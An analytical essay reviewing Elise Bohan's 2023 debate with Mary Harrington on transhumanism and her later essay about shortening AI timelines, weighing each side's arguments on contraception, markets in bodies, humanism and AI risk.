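Bohan debated the UnHerd columnist Mary Harrington at the magazine's premises in Westminster on 19 January 2023. The event sold out, according to UnHerd's *Mary Harrington & Elise Bohan* listing. The magazine published Harrington's opening remarks the next day and the recording, *The transhumanism debate* (2023), on 27 March.

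Harrington's side is much better represented in print. MercatorNet's *Are you just an 'ape-brained meatsack' in desperate need of a software upgrade?*, a report of the debate by a writer who shares Harrington's doubts, quotes only her. Bohan had addressed most of the same issues in her book and on RNZ the year before. Those earlier arguments show what a transhumanist of her kind can say, though they are not her replies in the debate.

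Harrington (2023) began by defining transhumanists, in terms she hoped Bohan would accept, as people who give human nature no special cultural or political status and think it morally necessary to improve on it with technology. She then joked that Bohan's side had already won, because the transhumanist era began with the contraceptive pill, legalised in the United States in 1960 and in Britain in 1961. In her account, the Pill differed from earlier medicine, which had tried to fix what was wrong with the body, because it interrupted normal female fertility for the sake of individual freedom.

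Bohan also thinks that the era has begun, but on RNZ she said that transhumanism itself started only around 1990, with a group of philosophers and AI scientists. Her date is compatible with Harrington's because she was dating a movement whose members knew what they believed, while Harrington was dating a practice.

Harrington blurred the two when she said that nearly every adult woman in the developed world is a transhumanist. She was answering a passage in which, by her paraphrase, Bohan suggests that few women call themselves transhumanists because men tend to be more abstract and systemic thinkers. Harrington argued instead that transhumanist women are too common to notice. But by her own definition, a transhumanist thinks it morally necessary to improve on human nature, and a woman who takes the Pill may only think that it is convenient and that the choice is hers. Harrington is right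 that people can adopt a technology without noticing the ideas behind it, but using it doesn't commit them to all of those ideas. Bohan's explanation also needs evidence, since women could have many other reasons to avoid a movement whose best-known figures are men.

Harrington's second argument was that six decades of experience show who benefits from reproductive technology. Feminists such as Shulamith Firestone had hoped it would liberate sexuality, but Harrington argued that it removed the social and legal norms that had managed fertility and replaced them with a market. In her view, people at the top do fairly well in this market, while poor, trafficked or otherwise vulnerable people, especially women, are more likely to have their bodies treated as goods. She expected the same of a cure for ageing, because it would be prohibitively expensive and might require tissue from other people,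 and rich people do not usually sell their eggs, wombs or plasma.

One of the two predictions in this argument is that only the rich will be able to afford the technology. The Pill is a poor precedent for that, because Harrington herself says that nearly every adult woman in the developed world has implicitly accepted that full personhood depends on such technologies, and few would have done so if only the rich could buy them. Governments that pay for pensions and nursing would also have a strong financial reason to make a treatment for ageing widely available. Bohan hopes that AI will create enough wealth for everyone, but that again depends on politicians sharing it out, and she has little faith in them.

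The other prediction, that markets in human bodies will grow and that poor people will do the selling, is stronger. Harrington could point to real markets in eggs and surrogacy. Bohan's best answer is probably the artificial womb, which would remove the need for surrogates. So some technologies would shrink these markets even if others enlarged them. Harrington also considered only the harms. Prostitution and the exploitation of poor women are far older than the Pill. To show that the Pill made matters worse, she would have had to compare the decades before and after it, including what women gained by choosing when to have children.

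Harrington's third argument was about morality: "You can't have transhumanism without throwing out humanism." Transhumanists appeal to freedom, kindness and dignity, but she thought these values rest on the belief that humans are special. If people are only "ape-brained meatsacks", she asked, what is wrong with a market in organs, with infanticide, or with engineering the masses to be more docile?

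Bohan had told RNZ that transhumanists are "on board with" humanist aims and want to go further. She could add that an insult to human brains is about what people can do and doesn't settle how much they matter. A person with a bad memory has the same rights as anyone else. Many philosophers also think cruelty is wrong because its victims can suffer, and that reason would still hold if people stopped believing in a special human nature.

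That defence works for some of Harrington's examples but not all. Bohan lists intelligence, curiosity, innovation and sentience among the things worth saving about humanity. Newborns and people with advanced dementia have little of the first three, so she would have to say that sentience alone is enough to protect them. The docility example is even more awkward for her, because she wants to change people's "animal programming" and writes that they need something like Huxley's soma to get through the transition. She therefore needs a clear rule about who may alter whom. Consent, the obvious candidate, would not protect children or people who cannot get work without the alteration.

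MercatorNet's writer also objected on religious grounds, arguing that nearly all transhumanists are atheists and so their philosophy conflicts with Judaeo-Christian belief. Bohan found in her thesis that transhumanism in this century is no longer exclusively atheistic.

Harrington did not think anyone could undo the technology. She called for resistance instead of acceleration, meaning that people should keep a humanist view of the person and defend those with least power. She discussed biotechnology but not AI, nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which are Bohan's main reasons for acceleration. Someone could therefore accept everything Harrington said about markets in bodies and still agree with Bohan that standing still is too dangerous. The two women were largely assessing different technologies. Harrington's warning applies best to enhancements that people buy individually, and Bohan's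 argument from survival depends on very few of those.

### From twenty years to ten

Griffith Review published Bohan's essay "The transhuman era" on 2 May 2023, a little over three months after the debate. The essay begins on a summer's day in England the year before, when Bohan looked up from her computer at the plane trees outside her office and felt tears in her eyes. "Did I really have less than ten years to live?" she wondered. She was thinking about AI, which she had expected to take a couple of decades to saturate the world.

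Her timelines had been getting shorter for some time. In her 2019 essay for the same magazine, she had adopted Hans Moravec's view that artificial minds would match human ones within the next century. By the time of the 2022 *Guardian* profile, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Transhumanism to humankind's rescue*, she thought that the world would look "pretty different" in ten years and that another ten would bring "a total event horizon", beyond which she could not see. On the summer's day in her later essay, she expected to die before 2033, a much more frightening prospect than being unable to predict the 2040s.

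Bohan does not say in this opening scene what changed her mind. In April 2022 Google had announced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, and OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions. She also worked among people who had studied the dangers of AI for a decade. Any of these could have been the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the summer she describes, so it cannot have changed her mind, but it may have encouraged her to write about her fear.

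Bohan asks a question in this line and attaches no probability to it, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. A person can be shaken by a possibility she thinks unlikely. The summary on Griffith Review's page about her suggests that she still saw two possible endings. It compares the story of the transhuman era to creation myths and religious tales of transcendence, with AI as an all-knowing force and a choice between destruction and "salvation" through digital immortality. The likeness to religious prophecy doesn't make the fear unfounded, but a historian of transhumanism would know how often people have believed they were living just before the end, and would want evidence that doesn't depend on the story's appeal.

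Some of that evidence concerns how fast AI has improved. By the end of 2026, more than four of the ten years had passed. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in Jones and Bergen's experiments, published less than three years after that summer. Results like this make a short timescale for capable AI more believable. They are much weaker evidence about whether such AI would kill anyone, which also depends on its goals, how much control people give it and whether they can take that control back.

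If Bohan's shorter timescale is right, it weakens part of the argument in *Future Superhuman*. She had hoped for wiser minds, either AIs or enhanced humans. Ten years is too short to raise even one generation of enhanced children, so the wiser minds would have to be AIs, and ordinary humans would have to build them quickly. The comforts she expected during the transition, such as a universal basic income, would also have to come from existing governments within a few election cycles. A shorter timescale makes AI safety research more urgent, but it is not a reason to speed up.

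### After May 2023

The essay is Bohan's latest dated work found so far. Searches found no writing, talks or posts from 2024 to 2026. This is weak evidence that she stopped working, since people can work for years without publishing under their own names.

Bohan's public record stops in May 2023, before she had published any full account of how a ten-year timescale would change her case for a superhuman future. Undated biographies do not show what she did afterwards. The page about her at Fairer Disputations, an online journal, still listed her FHI post in August 2026, more than two years after the institute had closed. FHI wrote in its closing statement that its former staff would continue their research at Oxford and elsewhere, but it did not say where each person went.
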